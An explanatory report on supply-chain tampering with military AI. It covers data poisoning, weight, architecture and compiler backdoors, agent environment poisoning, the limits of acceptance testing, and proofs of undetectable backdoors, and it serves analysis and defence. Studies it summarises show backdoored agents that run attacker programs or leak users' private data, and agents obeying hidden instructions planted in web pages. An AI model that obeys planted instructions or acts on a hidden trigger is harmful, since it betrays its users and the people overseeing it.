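# Undetected supply-chain compromise in black-box military AI systems

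## What a military AI system is made of and who supplies it

In a supply-chain compromise, an attacker tampers with a component of a product, or with the work of a company that supplies one, before the product reaches the buyer. The buyer then installs it without knowing about the tampering. Armed forces that buy artificial intelligence (AI) are vulnerable to such attacks because they seldom build a system from scratch. Other organisations supply the data, models, software, chips and often the computers that run the system, and the military buyer cannot see much of this supply chain.

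An AI system is also harder to check than ordinary software. A programmer can read a conventional program line by line and work out what each part does, but the part of an AI system that produces its judgements consists mainly of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. An attacker who can influence those numbers may be able to make the system behave normally in tests and differently later.

### Models, training and backdoors

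The model is the part of an AI system that turns an input, such as a radar image, into an output, such as the label "truck". It does this through a long series of calculations whose results depend on its weights, which are numbers learned in training and stored in a file. Large models have billions of weights. During training, a computer runs the model on an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this over a very large number of examples.

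Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so developers usually buy or download a general model, called a base model. They then train it further for a particular job, which is called fine-tuning. A base model trained on millions of ordinary photographs can already pick out edges, shapes and textures, so a much smaller set of radar images may be enough to teach it to recognize military vehicles. The fine-tuned model keeps much of what the base model learned, which can include things the buyer does not want.

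A backdoor is behaviour that someone deliberately places in a model and that appears only under a chosen condition, called the trigger. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) reproduces an example from 2017 in which a model classified a stop sign with a yellow square on it as a speed-limit sign. The 2017 researchers created this backdoor by data poisoning, which means altering the training data to change what a model learns. An attacker who can reach the finished model file can instead change the weights directly.

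Some writers call backdoors trojans. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, started the TrojAI programme in 2020 to research how to detect and remove them. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes trojans as dormant during normal testing.

### Two meanings of "black box"

People call a model a black box when they can see its outputs but cannot fully explain them. The obstacle may be scientific, since even the engineers who trained a model, with access to its weights, data and code, can only partly explain why it produced a particular output. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, count this limit among the properties that set AI apart from conventional software for a defence buyer.

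A supplier may also refuse to open its model for commercial reasons. Melina Beykou writes in *How AI is Quietly Becoming a Supply Chain Problem*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, that organisations buying AI-enabled products have little or no insight into the datasets, the training, the weights or the services that host and update the model. Outsiders cannot always tell how much access even a large buyer has. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre, wanted more information on whether OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had given the US military their raw weights, DefenseScoop reported.

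A buyer can remove only the commercial obstacle through negotiation, with a contract that requires the supplier to hand over weights and training records or to let inspectors in. The contract cannot produce an explanation that the supplier does not have. Anyone can download an openly published model and examine all its weights, but its outputs remain only partly explicable. Access to the weights is still useful because some of the methods that Reese and colleagues describe search them for backdoors.

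### The Targeting AI

Lugo and Davis, of Purdue University, tested US rules for buying software against a hypothetical military system and found that the rules had few provisions for tracing data and models. They modelled the system, "Targeting AI", on real programmes, including Project Maven, the Pentagon's effort to apply machine learning to intelligence material. Targeting AI combines optical imagery, radar and reports from intercepted signals, and recommends targets to a human operator, who makes the final decision.

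The system has to run on hardware close to the fighting, at what the military calls the tactical edge. Connections there are weak or intermittent, so the system cannot rely on a distant data centre. The program office, the government team that buys the system and manages it throughout its life, must therefore plan how to install the model locally, check it there and update it.

The human operator is a better safeguard against some failures than others. The operator can reject a bad recommendation, but if a backdoor made the model ignore any vehicle with a certain pattern on its roof, the operator would receive no recommendation about that vehicle.

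### From raw data to field updates

*SoK* (2026), a paper on AI security in critical infrastructure, defines the AI supply chain as "the full dependency stack needed to build, deploy, and operate an AI system". Lugo and Davis name no suppliers for the Targeting AI, but roughly the following parties would handle a system of its kind.

Building the system starts with data. Military aircraft, satellites and ground stations would collect much of the imagery and signals, and the program might buy more from commercial operators. Labellers, often a contractor's staff, then mark and name each vehicle or radar installation. The resulting dataset pairs each recording with the answer the model should learn. The buyer can look at its own recordings and spot-check the labels, but a complete check would mean redoing the labelling. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre issued *Artificial intelligence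 and machine learning* in March 2026 with agencies from seven other countries, including the US National Security Agency. According to this guidance, data poisoning can be hard to detect because datasets are so large and complex, especially if the data was already compromised at its source.

The base model usually comes from an AI company or a research group, which trained it for general use on data it chose. Some developers supply the weights as a file. Others keep them and sell access over a network, which would not suit a system that must run while disconnected. According to Beykou, Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, had more than 2.5 million public models in February 2026. The buyer normally sees a name, a version number, a licence and whatever documentation and test scores the developer chose to publish. TrojAI therefore concentrated on finished models. Reese and colleagues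 note that organisations using other people's models often have limited or no view of the original training data.

Engineers then need software to train and run the model. They usually rely on libraries such as PyTorch and TensorFlow, which in turn bring in many smaller packages. Smith and Ingram describe an attack in late 2022, when someone uploaded a package called "torchtriton" to the main public index of Python software, using the same name as a genuine component of PyTorch. The installation program gave priority to the public index, so some developers received the attacker's copy, which collected usernames, files and other data from their machines. A program office would see few of the packages a system depends on unless it asked for a software bill of materials, a list of the components in a piece of software.

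The chips have their own supply chain. Specialised firms design them, and the most advanced chips depend on a small number of fabrication and packaging hubs. Beykou regards this dependence as a danger even where every supplier is honest, because a political crisis could cut off the supply. The manufacturer supplies each processor with firmware and drivers, the low-level software that operates the hardware. The buyer sees a part number and a specification and can measure performance, but examining the circuits requires specialists.

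A fine-tuning contractor brings these parts together. Its engineers train the base model on the labelled military data, connect it to the sensors and the operator's display, and shrink it to fit the hardware in the field. One way to shrink a model is quantisation, which stores each weight less precisely, for example as an 8-bit whole number instead of a 32-bit decimal. This matters for security because the fielded model then differs from the one that came out of training. Smith and Ingram cite experiments in which quantisation itself triggered malicious behaviour. The contractor delivers the adapted weights inside a working product. The program office sees demonstrations, reports and the results of the acceptance test, which a system must pass before the buyer takes delivery, but it may see little of the training run.

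All this work also needs a host. The Targeting AI runs on military hardware in the field, but the contractor may well have trained it on a cloud company's servers and may store each version there. An office assistant running in the cloud depends on its host every day. The host supplies computing time and stored files, and the customer sees an account, a service agreement and perhaps a security certificate. NCSC-NZ warns that such arrangements can leave it unclear who is responsible for which protection.

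The supply chain continues after delivery. Lugo and Davis assume that the Targeting AI will need retraining as missions and conditions change. For each update, the contractor may use new data, new labels, newer libraries or even a different base model, and then send a package that a unit with a poor connection has to install and check. The unit sees a version number and release notes. The original acceptance test results may not hold for the new version, so the program office has to decide how much of the test to repeat.

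### How far armed forces rely on commercial models

The United States is the best-documented case. In July 2025 the Department of Defense signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes what the companies agreed to build, based on more than 400 pages of contract documents obtained through a lawsuit. The work ranged from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting", and the resulting prototypes became the basis of AI tools now on the department's classified networks.

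In May 2026 the department, which now also calls itself the War Department, announced in *Classified Networks AI Agreements* that eight companies had agreed to provide AI on networks rated Impact Level 6 and Impact Level 7, which carry classified information. The companies are SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. They cover several links of the supply chain, since OpenAI and Google develop models, NVIDIA designs chips, and Amazon Web Services and Oracle rent out computing.

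The department's use of generative AI has grown quickly. GenAI.mil, which it opened in December 2025, gives staff commercial models for office work and similar tasks. In *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026), James Mazol, a senior Pentagon technology official, said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the platform by September 2026, about 500,000 of them almost every day. He recalled that roughly 80,000 people had used generative AI at the start of the second Trump administration, when the department had "homebrew, bespoke models" from military laboratories. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026), published a day later, gives a weekly figure higher than Mazol's total. The two figures must have been counted differently, but on either one, more than half of the workforce has used the platform.

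The Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven and is supplied by the software company Palantir, is closer to targeting than office tools are. More than 100,000 personnel use it (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems. It also runs on commercial models. When the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic over limits on military use, it had to move Maven to other companies' models, and its technology chief, Emil Michael, conceded that it had been "solely reliant on one model" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

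User numbers are a rough measure of dependence, since they don't count the weapons that contain a commercial model or measure how much weight commanders give to the output. Lugo and Davis also distinguish platforms such as GenAI.mil, which the government obtains largely through licences, from AI on mission systems at the edge, where the program office is responsible for integration, verification and upgrades. The Targeting AI is in the second group, and its program office would have more say over the parts than a GenAI.mil user has.

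### Sabotage, error, drift and evasion

Most failures of an AI system are unintentional. If a labeller marks fuel trucks as missile launchers by mistake, the Targeting AI will learn the error. NCSC-NZ lists such poor-quality data as a risk but not as an intentional attack. A model can also get worse without anyone changing it, which engineers call drift. For example, if the training images all came from summer and the unit deploys in snow, the model's weights are unchanged but the conditions no longer resemble its training data.

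An enemy can also attack a sound model after delivery by changing what its sensors detect, which is called evasion. Smith and Ingram show a well-known case in which faint noise added to a photograph of a school bus made a model classify it as an ostrich. Evasion and a backdoor can look alike in use, since both involve an unusual input and a wrong output. But evasion exploits a weakness the model already has, and the attacker needs no access to the supply chain, whereas a backdoor is a weakness that the attacker planted beforehand and knows how to trigger.

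Even this distinction is not always clear. Reese and colleagues found that models can learn "natural trojans", which are false shortcuts in the training data, such as a constant association between cows and grass. Nobody planted them, but an attacker who discovers one may be able to use it like a trigger. Any of these causes may first appear to the program office as the same missed vehicle. They need very different remedies, because better data may fix an error or drift, while sabotage casts doubt on everything else that came from the same source.

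## How tampering upstream becomes hidden behaviour

### What counts as a successful backdoor

Someone who tampers with a model upstream, meaning before the military buyer receives it, has to get it through the buyer's tests and still be able to make it fail later. Researchers measure this with two numbers. The first is accuracy on ordinary inputs, which must stay close to that of an untampered model. A targeting AI that missed half of all vehicles, for example, would fail its acceptance test. The second is the attack success rate, the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the model does what the attacker intended. If the targeting AI ignored only one in a thousand vehicles marked with the trigger, the tampering would be of little use to an enemy.

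*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), the source of the stop-sign example, formalises both goals. The buyer accepts a model if its accuracy is at least a* on test images the attacker has never seen. The attacker therefore needs a model that meets this threshold but gives a different answer from an honestly trained model whenever the trigger is present.

Training can produce a model that works normally on ordinary images but gives a wrong answer when it sees the trigger, because training only pushes the model to match the labels in its examples. If nearly all the labels are right and a small share pair the trigger with a wrong answer, the model makes the fewest errors by learning both the task and the exception, and a large model has the capacity to do so. Learning the exception has almost no effect on accuracy for ordinary images, since they don't contain the trigger. In their traffic-sign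 model, Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons, the small calculating units of a network, that became active only when the trigger was in the picture.

Researchers first tested a backdoored model on handwritten digits. It misread 0.48% of ordinary digits, against 0.50% for a clean model, and gave the attacker's chosen answer on more than 99% of digits with the trigger. They then trained three backdoored sign detectors on 8,612 images of US roads, each with a different sticker as its trigger. The detectors' average accuracy on ordinary signs was between 87.1% and 90.2%, against 90.0% for a clean model, and they mistook 90% to 94% of stop signs with the sticker for speed-limit signs. A buyer might have noticed the roughly three-point drop in the least accurate detector by comparing it with a clean copy, but buyers seldom have one.

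### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning requires the least access. An attacker may only need to publish web pages that developers later collect, or to work for a company that labels images. The attacker doesn't need access to the model, because the developer's training on the poisoned data puts the backdoor into the weights.

Researchers long assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained language models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 documents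 that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They trained 72 models in total, including repeated runs and some variation in the amount of clean text.

A hundred poisoned documents failed, but 250 worked at every model size. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. When the team poisoned the fine-tuning of existing models, success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

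The result covers only raw models, before the further training that makes them useful. The team chose gibberish partly because it is easy to measure at that stage, and did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training. In a separate experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and continued training on clean text slowly weakened this backdoor.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that a backdoor planted in pretraining data can survive into a finished product. They trained models of up to 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens (word fragments), of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that types commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run a program of the attacker's choice. The largest agent issued the malicious command for 92.7% of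 test requests when the trigger was an ordinary-looking folder name, and for 10.5% when it was a rare string of symbols. These figures count a request if the agent issued the command in at least one of 32 attempts, so they overstate how often a single attempt would succeed. On ordinary tasks, the poisoned agents performed as well as clean ones.

The attack succeeded more often in larger models and much less often with less poison. When the researchers cut the poison to 2,500 documents, the agent issued the command for only 1.4% of requests with the rare trigger, in a single training run. So 250 documents may be enough to plant a crude backdoor in a raw model, but they are probably too few for a dependable one in a finished agent. Earlier work that Reese and colleagues summarise is consistent with this. Poisoning 0.1% of the initial training data had lasting effects for three of the four aims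 the researchers tried.

The main trace of the tampering is the poisoned material itself, if the developer kept the dataset. But the poisoned material may not look suspicious. Hu and colleagues got their best results from documents written as ordinary technical prose, which contain little that a filter would catch.

### Altered weights

An attacker can also supply a finished model that contains the backdoor. The attacker could be the original developer, who controls the training run, or anyone who can replace the model file on a sharing site or at a contractor. The backdoor changes only the model's weights. A file swapped by an outsider will differ from the genuine one, but if the developer planted the backdoor, there is no clean original to compare it with. Some theoretical constructions hide a backdoor so well that even full access to the weights may not reveal it.

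Fine-tuning changes the weights that store the backdoor, so it may weaken it. Gu and colleagues adapted their backdoored model for American traffic signs to Swedish ones by retraining its final layers on clean pictures. The Swedish model classified 74.9% of ordinary signs correctly but only 61.6% of signs with the trigger, while the trigger barely affected an equivalent model trained without the backdoor. The 25-point fall in the paper's summary comes from a version with a strengthened backdoor, which was also somewhat less accurate on ordinary signs.

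Whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning also depends on how the attacker made it. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022), Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues took backdoored models trained on German traffic signs and fine-tuned them on Belgian ones. A backdoor learned from poisoned data faded slowly, but one made by editing the weights directly disappeared after one pass through the Belgian data.

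A more recent study, *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), tested agents that write software. It started with backdoored models that obeyed the trigger every time. Clean fine-tuning cut the attack success rate to 20% in a model with 7 billion weights and to 7% in one with 30 billion. The developer's next step, reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks, left the rates at 20% and 8%. An attacker could prepare for this training. When the researchers treated the smaller model further before release, its final rate stayed at 76%.

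However, the clean version of the larger model solved 33.7% of a standard set of programming problems, while the backdoored release solved only 6.7%. A buyer who checked the release against the genuine model's published scores would have seen that something was wrong.

### Altered architecture and compilation

A model also has an architecture, which sets the calculations it performs and their order. The weights are the numbers used in those calculations. An attacker who can change the architecture, for example by publishing the code that others use to build their models, can add a path that stays inactive until the trigger appears.

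A backdoor in a model's architecture can survive even a complete replacement of the weights. Bober-Irizar and colleagues built three kinds of backdoored image model, then retrained them from scratch on photographs of faces. Retraining removed the backdoors made by poisoning data and editing weights, but the architectural one still reduced accuracy to the level of guessing whenever the trigger was present. Because the attacker could not know the new weights in advance, they could make the model fail but not choose which wrong answer it gave.

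Later designs give the attacker more control. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues, 2026) describes a hidden component in models that handle both pictures and text. When a certain word appeared, the component pushed the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction. A malicious provider had to control the published model but needed no access to the customer's data, fine-tuning or instructions. A single tampered part, such as the component that reads text, could affect image search, question answering and image generation all at once. An armed force that standardised on a tampered component would carry the backdoor into every program that used it.

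This route leaves a more visible trace than altered weights do, because the extra path appears in the model's list of operations. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025), a survey from the Alan Turing Institute, recommends keeping a trusted copy of the intended architecture and comparing the delivered model with it. In a user study cited in the survey, only 37% of professional reviewers noticed an inserted component, so reading the code may not be enough.

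Engineers usually compile a model before running it on a particular chip, translating it into fast instructions for that hardware. A malicious compiler can add a hidden path at this stage without changing the code that reviewers read. Later fine-tuning will not remove the path, and compiling the next update with the same tool will add it again.

A compiler that nobody has tampered with can still activate a backdoor in a model. Computers round numbers, so adding the same three numbers in a different order can change the last digit of the result. Compilers rearrange calculations to save time, which produces differences of a millionth or less. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, designed models in which these differences determine whether the backdoor's trigger works. They tested six models with three unmodified compilers on two kinds of hardware.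 Before compilation, the trigger had no effect and four backdoor detectors found nothing. After compilation, the trigger worked every time, and the answers to ordinary inputs stayed the same. An attacker would only need to supply the model, because the customer's engineers would activate the backdoor when they compiled it.

The researchers also examined 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face and found that compilation alone changed how 31 of them classified some inputs, although nobody had planted anything. The program office would therefore have to test the compiled Targeting AI on the hardware that the unit will use, rather than rely on tests of the contractor's laboratory version.

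### Compromised hosting and updates

An attacker can use a host or an update service to reach a model that has already passed its tests. A stolen administrator account or an insider may be enough to replace the model file. Childress and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers spliced a tiny hidden network into a trained image model at deployment, without any training data. The trigger worked more than 99% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by less than two percentage points.

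A change made this late may not be weakened by further training, but the next genuine update may overwrite it, so the attacker has to keep their access or compromise the updates too. The tampering leaves conventional traces. The running file no longer matches the file that passed the acceptance test, and the host's logs may show who replaced it. A customer who only sends requests over a network cannot compare the files without the host's help.

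Shared hosting adds another problem because a host may process several users' requests together in one batch to save computing time. Childress and colleagues report that a backdoor in the architecture can use this batching to read or alter another user's results. The disconnected Targeting AI would escape this attack, but a shared office assistant might not. Childress and colleagues also warn that examining only the software would not reveal a malicious circuit in a specialised AI chip.

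### Compromised tools and data used by agents

An agent is a model that carries out a task in steps, using tools such as web browsers, databases and other programs. Whoever controls one of those tools can feed the agent false data or hidden instructions while it works. This doesn't change the model's weights, so fine-tuning cannot remove it, and the evidence is in records of what the agent read and did. The same access can also create a lasting backdoor if developers train models on recordings of agents at work.

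*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri et al., 2025) compared three points at which an attacker could enter this process. The agents in the study handled simulated customer-service requests or navigated websites, and a backdoor made them send a user's private information to an outside server.

First the researchers poisoned the fine-tuning data directly. In customer service, 100 poisoned examples, or 2.5% of the data, produced an attack success rate of 97%. The threshold was sharp, since 80 examples produced a rate of only 1% and 40 had no effect. On the web tasks, poisoning 1% of the examples produced a rate of 99%.

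They then supplied a backdoored base model and fine-tuned it on thousands of clean examples. The attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time on customer service tasks and every time on web tasks. The backdoor persisted far more than Zhan and colleagues found. The two studies used different tasks, triggers and amounts of poisoned data, so a program office cannot assume either result applies to its own system.

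In the last case, which the researchers call environment poisoning, the attacker had no access to the training data or the model. Developers often collect training examples by recording a strong model as it works on its own. The researchers placed hidden instructions in a web page or tool that this model used. The model obeyed some of them, and recordings of those mistakes were used to train the new agent. With 5% of the customer-service examples contaminated, the finished agent obeyed the same instructions every time, compared with 17% without this training. For web tasks, contaminating 2.3% of the examples raised the rate from 41% to 92%.

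Reinforcement learning did not stop the attack. In customer service, it raised the share of tasks completed from 35% to 45%, but the attack success rate stayed above 99%. The training rewarded the agent for finishing the task, whether or not it leaked data along the way.

The best of four filtering programs flagged 69% of the contaminated web examples without rejecting any clean ones. More than 370 contaminated examples remained, and 225 had been enough for a backdoor to begin to form when the researchers poisoned the web data directly.

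These agents were far from ready for service. After training, those in the environment-poisoning tests completed only 44% of the customer-service tasks and 16% of the web tasks. A backdoor was also easier to notice when it interfered with the agent's task. When the trigger sent a web agent to the attacker's site, the attack worked 69% of the time, but the agent completed only 5% of its tasks. A backdoor that made the Targeting AI leave one vehicle off a long list would interfere very little with its task, so it could be harder to notice.

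### What a state could gain

Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer writing in a personal capacity, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) that the United States should secretly poison the military AI of rivals such as China and Russia. The most direct gain would be on the battlefield, where an enemy drone might fail to recognise American vehicles or mistake them for something else. The attacker could do the poisoning in peacetime and deny responsibility for it. Conti proposes running such operations as covert action, which under US law requires a formal finding by the president and notice to Congress.

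The doubt that poisoning creates may be as useful to an attacker as the errors themselves. Commanders who stop trusting a targeting system may go back to slower human methods, even if only a few of its outputs were wrong. Poisoning also takes the attacker fairly little effort, while the victim has to search enormous datasets and perhaps retrain its models.

Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, points out that an attacker may only need to leave corrupted material where a future system is likely to collect it, without ever breaking into a classified network. The poison can then lie dormant until a crisis. Because it may not require a break-in, the method is also available to criminals, commercial competitors and insiders, though they would have less use than a state for a backdoor that might not be triggered until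 a war years later.

Conti accepts that rivals can do the same to the United States, which he considers particularly exposed because its military systems draw on open-source, commercial and foreign data. His article is a legal and strategic argument, and he reports no operation of this kind. He writes that corrupted data may make misidentification more likely but cannot guarantee it.

### What stands in the attacker's way

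An attacker far upstream may not know which model an armed force will field, so poisoned web pages could end up in dozens of commercial models but not in that one. Hu and colleagues simulated an attacker who succeeded without knowing the model's design or its later training, but their experiment guaranteed that the poison entered the training data. The poisoning rate that gave the best results required 100 million tokens. If a larger model needed the same share, a training set a hundred times the size would require 10 billion. The experiment also used an agent that types commands, whereas a model that recognises vehicles in radar images learns from very different data, much of which the military collects itself.

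The poison then has to survive filtering and retraining. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that filtering training examples for quality can remove most of the poisoned ones. The sharp threshold in the customer-service experiment suggests that partial filtering can sometimes defeat an attack entirely, if the attacker planted only slightly more poison than the attack needed. Fine-tuning weakens some backdoors and leaves others almost intact, and each later update may do either. The attacker usually cannot test the fielded model to find out which has happened.

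A common trigger may appear by chance, for instance during the acceptance test, and expose the backdoor, but a rare one is harder to train into the model. Boisvert and colleagues found that a trigger resembling normal web-page text worked 98% of the time, while a random-looking string of similar length worked only 8% of the time with the same amount of poisoned data. The attacker also has to get a rare trigger in front of the system at the right moment. For the Targeting AI, that could mean painting a pattern on every vehicle that needs protection and hoping that the camera picks it up through dust, darkness or camouflage netting. Even if it does, the radar and the intercepted signals might still reveal the vehicle to the operator.

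Political risks remain even if the backdoor works. Conti warns that if a sabotaged system kills civilians, its owner may blame the state that tampered with it. Material planted on the public web could also end up in civilian systems or in the attacker's own.

An insider avoids many of these difficulties. An engineer at the fine-tuning contractor knows which model the program office will field, which sensors feed it and roughly how the acceptance test works, and can add poisoned data after the filtering. Conti considers recruiting an engineer the most promising route, but also the hardest and riskiest to arrange. A program office that worries only about its base model's internet training data would overlook the people best placed to plant a working backdoor.

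## Why acceptance tests and explanations can miss a backdoor

### The arithmetic of rare triggers

An acceptance test can expose a backdoor only if the trigger appears among the test inputs. Suppose a fraction p of the inputs in the testers' pool contain the trigger. One random input lacks it with probability 1 − p, so n independent inputs all lack it with probability (1 − p)^n. The table shows this probability for triggers of different rarity.

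| Share of inputs with the trigger | Chance that 10,000 tests include it | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | over 99.99% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 63% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 10% | about 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1% | about 3 million |

Testers can also use the same formula in reverse to estimate an upper limit on the failure rate of a system that passes every test. If a system passes all 10,000 tests, solving (1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.03%. Testers can then be 95% confident that the true failure rate is no higher than that, because a system with a higher rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of such sets of 10,000 tests.

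This bound holds only for inputs like those in the test. If no vehicle in the test images has the attacker's pattern on its roof, p is zero during the test, however many images the testers use. It could be close to one once the enemy paints the pattern on its vehicles. The formula also applies only if the inputs are independent, so 10,000 video frames of the same six trucks on one training range are much weaker evidence than 10,000 separate sightings.

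Even if the trigger appears during testing, the testers may not recognise it. The traffic-sign detectors that Gu and colleagues built misread roughly one in ten ordinary signs, with or without a backdoor. At that rate, a test of 10,000 ordinary signs produces about 1,000 errors. If a sticker causes five more, the testers have to notice that those five signs all have the sticker.

Testing every possible trigger is also impractical. A typical language model might have a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, which allows 50,000³, or 1.25 × 10^14, three-token phrases. Testing them all at a thousand phrases a second would take about 4,000 years, and each further token multiplies the time by 50,000. Images allow even more triggers, since a patch of ten by ten pixels with 256 shades of grey has more than 10^240 possible patterns, and each could appear in many positions.

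Finding a trigger can be easier than these figures suggest. A trigger that has to work through dust and from different angles must tolerate some variation, so many similar patterns will also activate the backdoor, and a tester needs to find only one. An examiner who has the weights can also calculate which inputs are likely to be triggers instead of guessing. But Reese and colleagues warn that attackers can use an abstract concept or the context of a conversation as a trigger, rather than a fixed phrase or pattern, and they consider traditional detection methods computationally infeasible for today's large language models.

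Some researchers hope to estimate a model's rare behaviour without waiting for it to appear in a sample. *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) sets out the Alignment Research Center's goal of understanding a network's outputs better than random sampling allows. It reports progress so far toward matching sampling in simple cases, such as networks with random weights and trained two-layer networks.

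### The theorem on undetectable backdoors

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, for some models, no examiner, however skilled, can find a backdoor that the tests missed, if certain widely held cryptographic assumptions are true.

In "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models", the attacker is a company that trains a model for a client, such as a bank that wants a model to approve or refuse loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on a sample of customers. But the company keeps a secret key that lets it work out how to change any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it. The company could then sell this service to applicants.

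Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient procedure can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. "Efficient" excludes methods such as exhaustive search, whose running time becomes impractical as the model gets larger. Their black-box examiner can only submit inputs and read outputs, while their white-box examiner receives everything. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) specifies this as all the weights, all other parameters and the training data.

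The black-box result applies to any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, and assumes that the attacker controls the whole delivered model. The attack relies on digital signatures, which computers also use to confirm that software updates are genuine. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature for a message, but anyone can check it with a public key. The attacker builds a signature checker into the model alongside the normal classifier. The checker treats one part of each input as a message and another part, such as the least significant digits, as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides the classifier.

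The only cryptographic assumption is that one-way functions exist, meaning calculations that are easy to do but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on them. Under that assumption, no efficient examiner can find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ, so p in the testing calculation is effectively zero. Watching the attacker use the backdoor does not help either, because a signature for one input does not work for another.

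A white-box examiner might still notice the signature checker, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide. The examiner would then know the model had a backdoor but could not trigger it. Fine-tuning might not remove the backdoor. The same researchers proved that an attacker can convert any network into a slightly deeper one that gives identical outputs and does not change under gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights.

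The white-box result is stronger but covers far fewer models. One version concerns a network with a single hidden layer, known as a random Fourier features model, which computes

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos( 2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ) ) ).

Here x is the input, and the sign of the sum is the answer, for example "approve" or "refuse". The algorithm draws the numbers gᵢ at random from a bell curve and trains only the output weights wᵢ. The attacker uses the client's data and follows the prescribed training exactly, but rigs the random draw. The rigged numbers look like ordinary draws from a bell curve but have a hidden regularity along one secret direction. When the attacker adds a small secret vector to the input, each cosine shifts by about half a period and changes sign, so the sum changes sign and the answer flips.

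An examiner could tell the rigged numbers from legitimate ones only by solving problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are infeasible to solve and use them as the basis for codes meant to withstand quantum computers. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for another type of network with one hidden layer. It relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, the task of finding a faint pattern that affects only a few of many variables.

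A client could demand mathematical proof that the company had run the right algorithm on the right data, and the rigged model would still pass. To rule out this backdoor, the client would also have to supply the random numbers the algorithm used or verify where they came from. However, the backdoor is easy to copy once somebody has seen it in use, because anyone who obtains an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to recover the key.

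### What the theorem does not cover

The theorem does not show that backdoors in ordinary trained models are undetectable. The white-box proof needs a first layer that stays random, but developers of modern networks train many layers, which could disturb the rigged numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept for this reason. They also suspect that backdoors made by data poisoning leave statistical traces. An examiner may well be able to find the stop-sign sticker, which is nothing like the secret vector in their construction.

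The white-box backdoor in the 2022 paper may also be less useful to an attacker than it seems. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out that the 2022 paper did not address whether an outsider could do as well without the key. In the lattice version, an outsider can efficiently find even stronger manipulations. Anyone can then evade the model, so the key gives its holder no advantage.

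Bogdanov and colleagues describe a different way to build a backdoor into deep networks. Someone with the key can change any input a great deal while barely changing the network's output, so two quite different objects could look alike to the system. Nobody without the key can efficiently find such pairs of inputs. Even an examiner with unlimited computing power could hardly tell the rigged weights from honest ones, because the two are almost identical statistically. The first layer must again be random and untrained, and it must compress the input. The later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and few models offered to buyers will meet all these conditions.

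In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) used models closer to those that people download. They added a faint pattern to some of the weights in the final layers of standard trained image classifiers, then covered it with random noise. On one common set of test images, the backdoor worked more than 93% of the time. Three existing detectors did little better than guessing, with an average score of 0.12 on a scale where 0 is chance.

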